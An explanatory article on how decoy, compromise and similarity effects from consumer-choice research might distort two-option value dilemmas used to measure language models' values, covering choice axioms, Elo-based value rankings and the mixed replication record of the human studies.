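# Do decoy and compromise options change which values language models choose?

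## How added options can change a choice, and how a model's values are measured

The decoy effect is a shift in choice between two options after someone adds a third that almost nobody picks. Marketing researchers reported it in 1982 in choices between consumer products. It contradicts many theories of choice, which assume that an unwanted extra option cannot make an existing one more popular. Researchers study the values of language models, the systems behind chatbots, by giving them value dilemmas, scenarios in which each available action serves some values at the expense of others. They infer from the answers which values a model puts first. These dilemmas often offer just two actions, and adding a third might change the result.

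In an invented dilemma of this kind, a roofing firm has a language model that answers staff questions. Dana, one of the roofers, has told the model in confidence that she had an epileptic seizure last month. Her supervisor, who is planning Monday's work, asks the model whether there is any reason to keep Dana off the high roof. The model can disclose the seizure or reply that it does not discuss colleagues' health.

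The choice set is the list of options the chooser sees, here {withhold, disclose}. The two attributes that matter most are how much the supervisor learns and how much privacy Dana keeps. The table shows scores on both for the two original actions and five others that someone might add.

| Action | Supervisor learns (0–10) | Privacy kept (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold: decline to discuss Dana's health | 2 | 9 |
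| Disclose: tell the supervisor about the seizure | 8 | 3 |
| Group message: tell the whole crew, leaving out when it happened | 6 | 1 |
| False assurance: say that Dana is in good health | 0 | 9 |
| Full file: forward everything Dana has said about her health | 10 | 0 |
| Phone call: tell the supervisor by phone, with no written record | 7 | 4 |
| Restriction only: say that Dana should stay off the roof, and give no reason | 5 | 7 |

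One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Disclosing dominates the group message, which gives the supervisor less information and is worse for Dana. Withholding does not dominate it, because the group message gives the supervisor at least some information. The group message is a decoy because only one of the two original options dominates it. Disclosing is the target, the original option that the decoy should make the model choose more often, and withholding is the competitor. If the model discloses more often when the group message is added, that is a decoy effect (also called the attraction effect or the asymmetric dominance effect). Adding the false assurance instead would reverse the roles, because withholding dominates it and disclosing does not. The model should then withhold more often.

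The compromise effect requires an added option that neither original option dominates. For example, forwarding the full file gives the supervisor more information than disclosing does, but is worse for Dana. Adding it makes disclosing the middle option instead of an extreme one, and a compromise effect occurs if this change makes the model choose disclosing more often. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) describes the same pattern with price and quality, where shoppers who would have bought the cheap product choose the better one after a still more extreme product makes it the middle choice.

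Stating only the restriction is a compromise option, a new action that partly serves both sides. Picking it does not show a compromise effect, in which an added option leads the model to choose one of the two original actions more often. The similar names make it easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

The last effect is the similarity effect, in which an added option takes choices mainly from the original option it resembles. The phone call is nearly the same act as disclosing, so a model inclined to disclose might now split its answers between the two, while a model inclined to withhold has no reason to change. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) traces the classic illustration to the economist Gérard Debreu, whose example involved two recordings of one piece of music. Later writers retold it with a red bus and a blue bus. A commuter who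 is evenly split between car and red bus will presumably still drive half the time after a blue bus is added, and the two buses will share the other half.

Dana and the scores in the table are invented. Unlike a product's price, an action's privacy score isn't listed anywhere, and whether one action dominates another can depend on which attributes the analyst considers. For instance, the false assurance is a lie, so adding a third column for honesty would put it further behind.

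### Two conditions on choice

Write P(i | S) for the probability that a chooser picks option i from the choice set S. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on the list. For any choice sets S and T that both contain i and j,

$$\frac{P(i \mid S)}{P(j \mid S)} = \frac{P(i \mid T)}{P(j \mid T)}.$$

Regularity asks for less. It requires only that a longer list never makes an existing option more likely, so that whenever T contains everything in S and possibly more,

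$$P(i \mid T) \le P(i \mid S) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S.$$

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule in 1959 that satisfies both. Each option has a positive strength v, and the chooser picks it in proportion to its share of the total strength on offer:

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}.$$

Dividing the formula for i by the formula for j cancels the sum and leaves v_i/v_j, which does not depend on S, so IIA holds. A new option adds a positive number to the sum, which lowers every existing probability, so regularity holds too. IIA implies regularity because, if the odds among the old options stay fixed, their probabilities must all fall in the same proportion to make room for the new one, and none can rise. Regularity does not imply IIA, since the old options' probabilities can also fall in different proportions.

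A convenient measure of a departure from IIA is the log-odds shift. With c for the competitor, t for the target and a for the added option, it is

$$\ln\frac{P(t \mid \{c,t,a\})}{P(c \mid \{c,t,a\})} - \ln\frac{P(t \mid \{c,t\})}{P(c \mid \{c,t\})}.$$

The newcomer's own share drops out, so an analyst can compare a newcomer that took 2% of the choices with one that took 25%.

Suppose that the model, given two actions, withholds half the time and discloses half the time. The second term of the formula is then ln 1, or zero. Four possible results after someone adds a third action, with withholding as competitor and disclosing as target, look like this:

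| Competitor / target / added (%) | Target's odds against competitor | Log-odds shift | Regularity | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 / 60 / 2 | 1.58 | 0.46 | broken | broken |
| 30 / 45 / 25 | 1.50 | 0.41 | holds | broken |
| 25 / 25 / 50 | 1.00 | 0 | holds | holds |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 1.00 | 0 | holds | holds |

At 38/60/2, disclosing has risen from 50% to 60% even though an option was added, which violates regularity. The log-odds shift is ln(60/38), or about 0.46. If the added option was the group message, this is a textbook decoy effect, because the model hardly ever sends the message but discloses more often when it is available.

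At 30/45/25, both original actions have lost share, so regularity holds. Withholding lost 20 points and disclosing only 5, so the odds moved from even to three to two in favor of disclosing. The log-odds shift is nearly as large as before, but the cause may be quite different. If the added option is a near-copy of withholding, such as a reply that sends the supervisor to the personnel office, the similarity effect alone could produce these figures. A violation of IIA is therefore weak evidence for a decoy effect unless the added option was a decoy and the model rarely chose it.

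When the three options' choice shares are 25%, 25% and 50%, the added option gets half of all choices and reduces the other two options' shares equally. Luce's rule fits these shares exactly, with strengths of 1, 1 and 2.

The last result, 20/20/60, also fits Luce's rule, this time with strengths 1, 1 and 3. Suppose the added option is the restriction without a reason, an attractive compromise, and an analyst labels disclosing with truthfulness, withholding with privacy, and the restriction with both privacy and protection. With two actions on the list, truthfulness and privacy were each on the chosen side in half the answers. With three, privacy is on the chosen side in 80% and truthfulness in 20%. The values the model serves look very different, even though its choices violate neither condition. Models often choose such a compromise when researchers offer one, so this could happen in practice,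 and a test that checks only for violations of the conditions will miss it.

Breaking the condition is not always a fault. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a polite person who will not take the last apple from a basket but will take one when there is another. The extra apple is relevant because it changes what taking an apple means. In Dana's case, a list that includes forwarding the full file might suggest that the firm permits its model to share health information. A model that discloses more readily after seeing that list would be responding to a hint about the rules.

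### From choices to a ranking of values

Dana's dilemma has the form that several research groups use to measure what a model values. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to build 1,360 everyday dilemmas. GPT-4 expanded each short action, such as eating food one dislikes, into a situation, a conflict and a question about whether to take the action. For each of the two answers, it then wrote a bad outcome, listed the people affected and named the values at stake for them. In one dilemma, a friend has gone to great trouble over a dish that the guest dislikes. A model that says to eat it has selected care and neglected honesty. A model's preference for a value is the number of times it selected that value minus the number of times it neglected it, adjusted for how common that kind of value is in the dataset.

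The dataset covers 301 values, and the differences between models can be large. GPT-4-turbo leaned toward truthfulness by 9.4%, while Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, leaned away from it by 9.7%. On conflicts similar to Dana's, Chiu and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo favoured transparency and related values over privacy. This goes against OpenAI's published principle of protecting people's privacy. The weighted counts were 7.5 to 6.0, so that finding is based on only a few choices.

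A successor, LitmusValues, uses harder cases and a different scoring method. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, drew 16 value classes, among them Truthfulness, Privacy and Care, from principles that OpenAI and Anthropic had published. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote dilemmas with two possible actions each and labelled each action with the values that support it. The dataset, AIRiskDilemmas, is made up of 3,000 of these dilemmas. People who checked 150 of them gave the labels' fit with the actions an average rating of 4.25 out of 5. LitmusValues counts each of a model's choices as a win for the values behind the chosen action over those behind the other, and uses these wins to calculate Elo ratings, as used in chess.

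*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), which ranks chatbots for individual users, sets out the arithmetic. If two competitors have ratings R_a and R_b, the expected score of the first is

$$E_a = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}.$$

When a value wins, its rating rises by K(1 − E_a), where E_a is its expected score and K is a constant, set to 32 in that paper. If Truthfulness and Privacy both start at 1000 and the model discloses Dana's seizure, Truthfulness scores 1 against an expected score of 0.5, so it gains 16 points and Privacy loses 16. Truthfulness then has a predicted probability of 0.55 of winning the next such contest, so a second win would add only about 14.5 points. After thousands of contests, the ratings are used to rank the values from 1 to 16.

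The leading models of early 2025 all ranked Privacy first or second but differed on Care. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher told to grade only technique finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 reported it to human overseers, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. The dilemma offered only those two options, though a human teacher would probably think first of speaking to the student.

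Researchers disagree about how to credit the labels. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, object that simple counting treats all the values attached to an action as equally preferred. In their example from DailyDilemmas, which resembles Dana's, Emma must decide whether to reveal her health status. Revealing it carries six labels, from honesty to love, any one of which might account for the choice. They instead use TrueSkill, a method for rating individual players from team results, which gives each value an estimated rating and a margin of uncertainty. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) avoids the problem by asking for the single dominant value behind each option. Both methods credit values more carefully than simple counting but keep the two-action format.

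### Why two-action rankings may not carry over

A ranking of values is useful only if it helps predict choices outside the test. Chiu and colleagues offer theirs as an early warning of risky behaviour, and they give evidence that it is stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices revealed more consistent values across five settings, such as healthcare and education, than its answers did across five wordings of a direct question about its values (0.76 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). Longer reasoning made little difference, and in most model families neither did model size. Across 28 models, those that rated Privacy higher also tended to do better on HarmBench, a separate test of resistance to harmful requests. These checks vary the setting, the model and the length of reasoning, but none of them adds an action to a dilemma.

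If v = 10^(R/400), the Elo formula becomes v_a/(v_a + v_b), which is Luce's rule for two options, also called the Bradley–Terry model. Treating the ratings as strengths that also determine choices among three or four options assumes Luce's full rule, and therefore IIA. Bakshi and colleagues point out that two-action data can test a weaker consequence of the rule: if A beats B at odds of two to one and B beats C at two to one, then A should beat C at four to one. But these data can't show whether IIA holds, because they don't show what happens to the odds between A and B when C is also an option.

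Bakshi and colleagues then tested the full rule by having four language models judge chatbot answers. Each judge chose the best of three answers to the same prompt. One answer came from model S, one from an unrelated model T, and the third from either a close relative of S or another unrelated model of similar strength. Under IIA, the third answer's source should not affect the odds between T and S. When it was a relative of S, the log-odds of T over S rose by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). This is a small similarity effect, raising the odds by about a tenth. The judges were choosing answers, not values, so the result shows only that model choices can depart from Luce's rule on a list of three.

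The shift also shrank to 0.03, with an interval that includes zero, when the researchers compared odds within each prompt instead of pooling choices over all 200 prompts, though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, and pooling can turn this into an apparent violation of Luce's rule. The same thing can happen with value dilemmas. If disclosing has strength 9 and withholding 1 in half of the dilemmas, and the reverse in the other half, the pooled split is 50/50. Adding an action with strength 9 in the first half and 1 in the second changes the pooled shares to 28% disclosing, 44% withholding and 28% for the new action. The log-odds of disclosing over withholding shift by −0.43, even though Luce's rule holds in every dilemma.

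To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the probability of each choice within one dilemma, which the usual procedure doesn't show. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then either samples a token according to those probabilities or always takes the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. DailyDilemmas uses greedy decoding, and so does LitmusValues wherever the model allows it. The model would then give the same answer to Dana's dilemma whether its probability of disclosing was 51% or 99%, and a decoy that raised that probability from 55% to 70% would go undetected. Researchers could detect the change by sampling repeatedly, or by using the token probabilities where a provider reveals them.

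Position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its place or label in the list, can also change a choice. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answers to exam questions from slot A through slot D. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, varied by as much as 56.9 percentage points. The gap was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 when it answered directly without examples, and almost zero for models that reason at length before answering. These small gaps may not carry over to dilemmas, which have no right answer for a capable model to find regardless of position.

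Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten frontier models 20 moral dilemmas and separately varied the order, the labels and the direction of the question. All 23 model configurations showed at least one bias unrelated to the dilemma's content. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a pull of 0.42 toward the affirmative answer, even with order and labels balanced. The LitmusValues prompt lists acting as "Action 1" and not acting as "Action 2", so its results can't distinguish a preference for acting from a preference for the first slot or the label 1. Adding an "Action 3" changes the slots and labels as well as the content, and any of these changes could affect the odds of choosing Action 1 over Action 2.

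## The original consumer experiments and the explanations offered

The first decoy experiments described each product with only two numbers, so anyone could check whether one option dominated another. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. A beer had a price and a quality rating from a blind taste test, a car had a ride quality and a gas mileage, and a restaurant had a driving time and a number of stars. Neither product in a pair dominated the other.

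Huber and colleagues tried four positions for the decoy and used beer to illustrate them. The last column gives the target's average gain over all six kinds of product.

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality (0–100) | Target's average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 | |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 | |
| Range decoy | $1.80 | 40 | 13 |
| Extreme range decoy | $1.80 | 30 | 13 |
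| Frequency decoy | $2.20 | 50 | 4 |
| Range-frequency decoy | $2.20 | 40 | 8 |

The target is 20 points lower in quality than its competitor. A range decoy is lower still, which widens the quality range from 20 points to 30 or 40 and might make the target's deficit look smaller. A frequency decoy is priced between the other two options, which might draw attention to price, the target's strength, or make the target's 80-cent advantage feel larger. A range-frequency decoy both widens the quality range and adds an intermediate price.

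On average the target's share rose by 9.2 points, and only about 2% of choices went to the decoy. The gain was 16 points for television sets and 13 for cars, but 2 for lotteries. Each comparison used 33 to 40 answers with a decoy and about 100 without one, so a ten-point change in any one comparison could easily be chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, since the target gained in 18 of 24 comparisons. But the less popular of the two films lost share with both decoys meant to help it.

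Two weeks later, 93 of the students faced the same choices again with the decoys removed. Students switched between target and competitor in 109 cases, and in 63% of these they had picked the target when the decoy was there. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without, a much smaller difference than the one between groups. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

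### Reasons, and having to give them

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who can't decide between two products look for a reason they could give for choosing one, and that a decoy supplies it. Whether price matters more than quality is a matter of taste, but nobody can dispute that the target is better than the decoy. Simonson predicted the compromise effect from the same idea, since someone torn between two attributes can say that the middle product offers some of each.

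The main experiment had 372 marketing students. For beers and for cars, each student saw either the pair alone, the pair plus a decoy for the first product, or the pair plus a decoy for the second. The beers cost $1.90 and $2.80, with quality ratings of 65 and 75. Each beer's decoy had the same quality rating but cost 30 cents more. One car had a smoother ride and the other got better gas mileage.

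| Target | Share without a decoy | Share with its own decoy | Share with the competitor's decoy | Log-odds shift from its own decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer | 31% | 43% | 19% | 0.55 |
| $2.80 beer | 69% | 77% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Smoother car | 39% | 62% | 23% | 1.08 |
| More economical car | 61% | 76% | 33% | 0.75 |

Simonson promised randomly chosen students that their answers would stay confidential. The others had to print their names and initial each page. He told them that a booklet would list their choices by surname, that the class would evaluate them, and that they might have to justify them. On average, a product's share was 23.5 points higher with its own decoy than with its competitor's in the confidential group, and 41 points higher in the group expecting an audience. The decoy for the $1.90 beer gave students a reason to choose that beer, but those expecting an audience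 chose it hardly more often than the others did (44% against 42%). Simonson infers that they thought their classmates would respect the better beer.

The compromise effect was also large. Across five kinds of product, an option's share averaged 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle than when it was at an extreme. For example, a calculator with 16 functions got 48% as the middle option and 26% as an extreme one. Its rivals also changed between those two lists, so its position may not explain all of that difference.

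Batteries gave a cleaner test, because every student chose between the same two. One lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion, and the other lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) report that 57% of students chose the 12-hour battery when the list showed only those two. The share was 66% when the list also showed an out-of-stock 10-hour battery, and 40% when it showed an out-of-stock 16-hour battery instead. Students couldn't choose the out-of-stock battery, so listing it can only have affected the shares by changing how they judged the other two.

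Expecting to justify the choice strengthened the compromise effect in a pilot study with 147 students, but in the main experiment the average difference was 2.6 points and not significant. Simonson writes in the abstract that both effects tend to be stronger among people who expect to justify their decisions, which is more than the main experiment supports. A follow-up suggests why the two effects might differ. Simonson asked 100 psychology students to predict how a class would react to each choice. They expected a product that dominated another to be easier to defend and to draw less criticism. They also expected a middle product to draw less criticism, but did not expect it to be easier to defend. Some described people who always pick the middle as "wishy washy".

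In another study, 21 students talked aloud while choosing. One had rated the importance of a supermarket's distance 10 out of 10 and its variety 4, and first chose the nearest store. The student then noticed that one of the other two stores was closer and had more variety than the third, and switched to it, even though that comparison did not involve the nearest store. The switch illustrates the decoy effect, though the reasons people give while choosing may not be their actual reasons.

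The best-known example of a decoy is a subscription offer from *The Economist*: web access for $59, the print edition for $125, or both for $125. In the 2008 book *Predictably Irrational*, Dan Ariely reported that 16% of a group of MIT business students chose the web, 84% chose both and none chose print alone. Without the print-only offer, 68% chose the web and 32% chose both. Adding that offer therefore raised the log-odds of choosing both over the web by 2.4, more than twice the largest shift in Simonson's experiment. Koscielniak and Tyszka (2019), in *Nieistotne alternatywy wyboru mają znaczenie*, credit Ariely's account with reviving interest in an effect that Tyszka had studied in 1977. The result is thin evidence, because the students bought nothing and the experiment tested only one offer. Readers also learn from the print-only option that print alone costs $125, which makes the web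 access in the bundle look free. Several later attempts to repeat the other consumer findings failed, so how well those hold up is a separate question.

### Explanations based on comparing the options

If decoys work by stretching the range of an attribute, a wider stretch should have a larger effect. The extreme range decoy stretched the range of quality twice as far as the ordinary one, but the target gained 13 points with both. Simonson and Tversky considered the explanation refuted, citing further experiments by Huber and Puto and by Wedell. However, a 1995 meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee found range effects.

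The dominance explanation predicts that a decoy works when people notice that the target beats it and are otherwise undecided. *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space* (Ariely and Wallsten, 1995) offers a version that does not require an audience, in which people actively look for dominance because it simplifies the task. Simonson's results fit the dominance explanation well, but Huber's beer results fit it less well. The target dominates the frequency decoy as plainly as it dominates the range decoy, differing from each on a single number, yet the frequency decoy's 4-point effect was not statistically significant. Strict dominance is also not necessary. When Simonson and Tversky added a larger microwave oven at 10% off to a pair that were both 35% off, the share of the smaller oven of the same make rose from 43% to 60%, though it did not dominate the added oven.

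A third explanation starts from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Simonson and Tversky extended it to comparisons within a list, where an option's disadvantages relative to the others count for more than its advantages. Tversky and Simonson's *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993) presents a formal model in which an option's value depends partly on such comparisons.

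A simplified version shows how the arithmetic works. Treat 40 cents and 10 quality points as equally important, call each one unit, and count disadvantages double. The $1.80 target is two units better than the competitor on price and two worse on quality, for a score of 2 − 4 = −2. The competitor's score is also −2, so the two are level. Now add the range decoy, at $1.80 and quality 40:

- The target is one unit better on quality and equal on price, which adds 1 and brings its total to −1.
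- The competitor is three units better on quality but two worse on price, which adds 3 − 4 = −1 and brings its total to −3.

The target now leads by 2, as it does with the extreme range decoy, but it leads by only 1 with each of the other two decoys. In this version the lead depends only on how far the decoy undercuts the competitor's price, which is 80 cents for both range decoys and 40 cents for the others. This is close to what Huber and colleagues found. Their target gained 13 points with each range decoy and less with the others, though only the differences from the frequency decoy were statistically significant.

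The same rule produces a compromise effect. If the decoy is replaced with a beer at $3.40 and quality 90, the $2.60 beer is in the middle. Its total is −4, against −6 for each of the extremes, because it is never far behind either of the others on price or quality. Simonson and Tversky found this effect with cameras from a store catalog. Students divided evenly between models at $169.99 and $239.99, but when a $469.99 model was added, 57% chose the middle one and 22% the cheapest.

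The rule needs a correction because people don't always treat the two extremes alike. When people chose between a $39.99 cassette player and a $149.99 one, 51% chose the cheaper. When a $64.99 player was also available, 9% chose the cheapest and 43% chose the most expensive. People seemed to avoid the lowest quality on the list but not the highest price. Simonson and Tversky speculated that this was because quality is the goal of a purchase and price is only the means.

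In other theories, people make these comparisons one at a time. They compare two options on one attribute, credit the winner, move on to another pair, and stop when one option has enough credit. A decoy helps the target because the target wins or ties every comparison with it, while the competitor loses some. The effect should therefore be weaker when people have to decide quickly, and it should depend on which pairs they look at. Huber and colleagues sketched a simple tally of this kind. If a tie counts as half a win, the target beats the competitor by 2.5 to 2 with a range or frequency decoy and by 3 to 2 with a range-frequency decoy. The range-frequency decoy should then work best, but it didn't. Huber and colleagues suggest that people find dominance harder to spot when the target and decoy differ on both attributes.

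*Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) cites eye-tracking studies in which people typically compared two options at a time on a single attribute. It proposes a formula that adds up such comparisons, without modelling their order:

$$V(x;X)=\sum_{n}\sum_{y \in X \setminus x}\frac{x_n}{x_n+y_n}.$$

Here x_n is option x's score on attribute n, and each fraction measures how x compares with one other option on that attribute. In Dana's dilemma, disclosing scores 8 for what the supervisor learns and 3 for privacy, while withholding scores 2 and 9. The formula gives disclosing 8/10 + 3/12 = 1.05 and withholding 2/10 + 9/12 = 0.95. Adding the group message, with scores of 6 and 1, raises the totals to 2.37 for disclosing and 2.10 for withholding, so disclosing's lead grows from 0.10 to 0.27. Adding the false assurance instead, with scores of 0 and 9, puts withholding ahead, 2.45 to 2.30. The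 formula therefore predicts a decoy effect in either direction, but the size of the effect isn't meaningful because the scores are invented.

### Learning from the list

All of these explanations treat the effect as a quirk of how people compare options. But it might be sensible if an uncertain chooser can learn something about the first two options from the others.

Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, shows why uncertainty alone cannot violate regularity. If an option's apparent value is its true value plus a random error, and people take whichever option looks best, then A is chosen from a list of three only when it looks better than both B and C. That can't happen more often than A looking better than B. For adding C to make A more likely to be chosen, something about C has to change the chooser's estimate of A or B.

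Howes and colleagues (2016), in *Why contextual preference reversals maximize expected value*, model a chooser who has a noisy estimate of each option's overall value and also observes how the options rank on each feature. Using both kinds of information gives the best choice on average, and produces preference reversals like those in the experiments.

The logic is easier to see in a simpler case, where the chooser knows nothing about the target, competitor and decoy, so all six rankings are equally likely. The target has an even chance of being better than the competitor. The chooser then learns that the target is better than the decoy, which leaves three possible rankings from best to worst: target, decoy, competitor; target, competitor, decoy; and competitor, target, decoy. The target beats the competitor in two of the three, so the probability that it is the better of the two rises from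 one half to two thirds.

Being better than the decoy is evidence that the target is good only if the decoy could have turned out better than the target. If an experimenter made the decoy by copying the target and making it worse, the chooser learns nothing about the target's merits from the comparison. Choosers who don't know how the options were made may still treat it as evidence, and whoever wrote the list can exploit that.

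People can also learn about other people's tastes from a list of products. Huber and colleagues suggested that a student who wants to choose what others would choose might assume that every product on the list is popular, so a decoy near the target makes that kind of product seem in demand. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, found support for this with beer, cars and television sets. For the compromise effect, *Extending Compromise Effect Models* describes an argument by Wernerfelt and others that shoppers may not know what a feature is worth to them, but they know roughly how their tastes compare with other people's. If the products on the shelf reflect the range of tastes in the market, a shopper with average tastes should take the middle one.

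Some results don't fit the idea that people are learning about the market. Simonson and Tversky still found the compromise effect when they first showed everyone five cameras, including the three in the test. They also had students choose between gifts of cash and book coupons after some earlier choices. When the earlier gifts had priced a coupon at $5, 73% took the gift with more cash, against 47% when the earlier price was $15. The students couldn't learn from the earlier gifts what a book was worth to them. Simonson and Tversky also describe an unpublished study in which Payne, Bettman and Simonson let people play the bets they chose, with all the odds and payoffs stated. Bets were still 17% more popular on average when they dominated another bet. This result is less of a problem for Howes and colleagues, because people can know every number in a bet and still miscalculate what it is worth.

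### Which explanations could apply to a language model

The range explanation comes from research on human perception, where people judge a size or a price against the others they can see. A language model receives prices as text and may not compress them the same way, and most value dilemmas have no numerical scale to stretch. The accounts based on eye movements don't transfer directly either, since a model's network processes the whole prompt instead of glancing from one option to another. But a model that writes out its reasoning does compare options one after another, and an early remark that one action is plainly better than another could sway the final answer, much as it did for the student choosing a supermarket. If so, the decoy effect should be larger when the model reasons in writing than when it answers at once.

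It is less clear how loss aversion would apply to language models. A model loses nothing by picking a bad beer, but it learned from text by people who complain about bad ones, so it could still weigh losses more heavily than gains. The cassette player results suggest that if a model facing a dilemma treats honesty as the goal and privacy as a side condition, adding a middle action might draw many more choices away from the least honest action than from the least private one.

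Simonson's explanation carries over most easily to language models, because people give reasons in writing. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which puts a model in a position rather like that of the students who expected the class to evaluate them. If the explanation applies to models, asking a model to defend its choice should enlarge the decoy effect. But the need to justify a choice can't explain every such effect. Natenzon starts from Lea and Ryan's report of similar reversals in female túngara frogs choosing mates, and frogs don't have to justify their choices to others.

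To learn from the list of options, a chooser only needs to be uncertain and able to draw inferences, so this explanation could apply to models as well as people. Two predictions distinguish it from the other explanations. First, a model that can calculate a bet's value exactly has little to learn from a dominated bet, so the effect should be stronger in dilemmas, where values are uncertain, than in gambles. Second, the effect should shrink if the model is told that someone added the third option at random or made it by worsening one of the others.

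Unlike Huber's students, language models have probably been trained on accounts of the decoy effect, including the *Economist* offer. A model given two beers and a decoy might therefore reproduce the textbook result, or avoid it because textbooks describe it as a mistake. Neither response would reveal much about what the same model does when someone adds a group message to Dana's dilemma.

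## How well the consumer findings replicate

In 2014 two groups of researchers reported that the decoy effect mostly disappears when people see, taste or read about products instead of comparing numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) repeated the only five published studies they knew of that had found the effect with anything more natural than a table of prices and ratings, and none of the results replicated.

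One of the five was the subscription offer from *The Economist*. Four years before Ariely's book, Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan tried it on 59 MBA students. Adding the print-only option raised the share choosing print and web together from 43% to 72%. When Frederick and colleagues gave the same offer to 256 people picnicking in Boston, the share fell from 26% to 23%, and among 2,003 web users it fell from 25% to 21%. The small drops are consistent with the decoy taking some of the choices, as 9% of the picnickers and 18% of the web users chose print alone. The odds of choosing print and web together over web alone hardly changed in either group.

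Another of the five used short verbal descriptions of restaurants. Sen reported in 1998 that a decoy raised the share of people choosing a restaurant with good food and a bad atmosphere from 38% to 61%. But Sen left out the 18 people who chose the decoy, and including them lowers the 61% to about 37%. Frederick and colleagues found no effect among 199 new participants.

### Pictures, tastes and words

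Frederick and colleagues also ran 19 new studies in which at least one attribute was not presented as a number. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and one group also tasted grape at half strength. Adding the weak grape drink lowered the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%. None of the 19 studies found a significant decoy effect. The only significant result was in the opposite direction, when adding a bottle labelled "Duck Fart Spring Water" lowered the share choosing another spring water from 70% to 52%.

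Frederick and colleagues call this reversal a repulsion effect. It was less common than the raw shares suggest. The target's share fell in 14 of the 19 studies, but any added option that attracts a few choices will tend to lower the others' shares, as it does under Luce's rule. In a choice of hotel rooms, the target's share fell from 70% to 67% while its competitor's fell from 30% to 20%, so the target gained relative to its competitor. The log-odds of choosing the target over its competitor fell in 12 studies and rose in 7, with an average change of about −0.1. These results are no evidence of a decoy effect and only weak evidence of a general repulsion effect.

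These studies mostly used different products from the earlier studies, so something other than the missing numbers might explain the results. In a better test, Frederick and colleagues kept the options the same and changed only the format. People chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33, and the decoy was a 28% chance of winning $30. Some read the chances as percentages, while others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. Another pair of gambles had larger prizes. For televisions, some people read a picture-quality rating, while others saw a sharper or blurrier image.

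| Choice and format | Target without decoy | Target with decoy | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gambles, percentages | 21% | 37% | 0.77 |
| Small gambles, wheels | 34% | 35% | 0.03 |
| Larger gambles, percentages | 14% | 28% | 0.87 |
| Larger gambles, wheels | 24% | 26% | 0.12 |
| Televisions, ratings | 33% | 57% | 1.00 |
| Televisions, images | 53% | 35% | −0.73 |

The reversal with television images may not be real. It fell just short of statistical significance, and it disappeared when Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with 4,033 web users and corrected for people who seemed to be clicking at random.

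Asking people to put their own numbers on the options didn't reliably restore the effect. In a further study, people looked at the wheels and estimated the chances. Their estimates were accurate, averaging 71% for the safe gamble and 28% for the risky one, but the decoy had no effect even on those who gave their estimates before choosing. Rating the television images first did produce a small effect, raising the target's share from 34% to 41%.

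Frederick and colleagues sorted their results by how people learned about the options:

| Information about the options | Tests | Significant decoy effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers for every attribute, plus images or words | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute without numbers | 27 | 0 |

One of the two successes in the middle row used materials from a 1987 study by Ratneshwar, Shocker and Stewart. These materials described each product's quality both as a number and in words. When Frederick and colleagues removed the number and kept the words, the effect disappeared.

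The second group had similar results. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts to produce the effect, using 23 kinds of product and 73 sets of options with a decoy. Only 11 attempts succeeded, significantly fewer than expected from the studies' statistical power. A 5% significance threshold would yield four or five successes by chance, so the effect was probably present in some of them. But with pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, it appeared no more often than chance would produce.

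### Conditions for a fair test

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that many of these studies could not have shown the effect. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) lists the obstacles they identified:

- People already have a strong preference between the two original options.
- They don't easily notice that the target dominates the decoy.
- They differ in how much weight they give each attribute.
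- They strongly like or dislike the decoy itself.

For example, a decoy can sway someone choosing a restaurant who is unsure whether ten more rating points are worth another $10, but not someone who has already decided that they are.

Simonson (2014), in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, argued that other influences on a choice usually matter more than a decoy, so it is unsurprising that the decoy effect is often absent. Simonson also wrote that Frederick and colleagues should have copied the earlier studies more accurately, and that most of Yang and Lynn's studies did not properly test the effect. In an interview with Lee (2014) for Stanford's business school, Simonson said that people looking at television pictures judge each one by itself rather than in relative terms.

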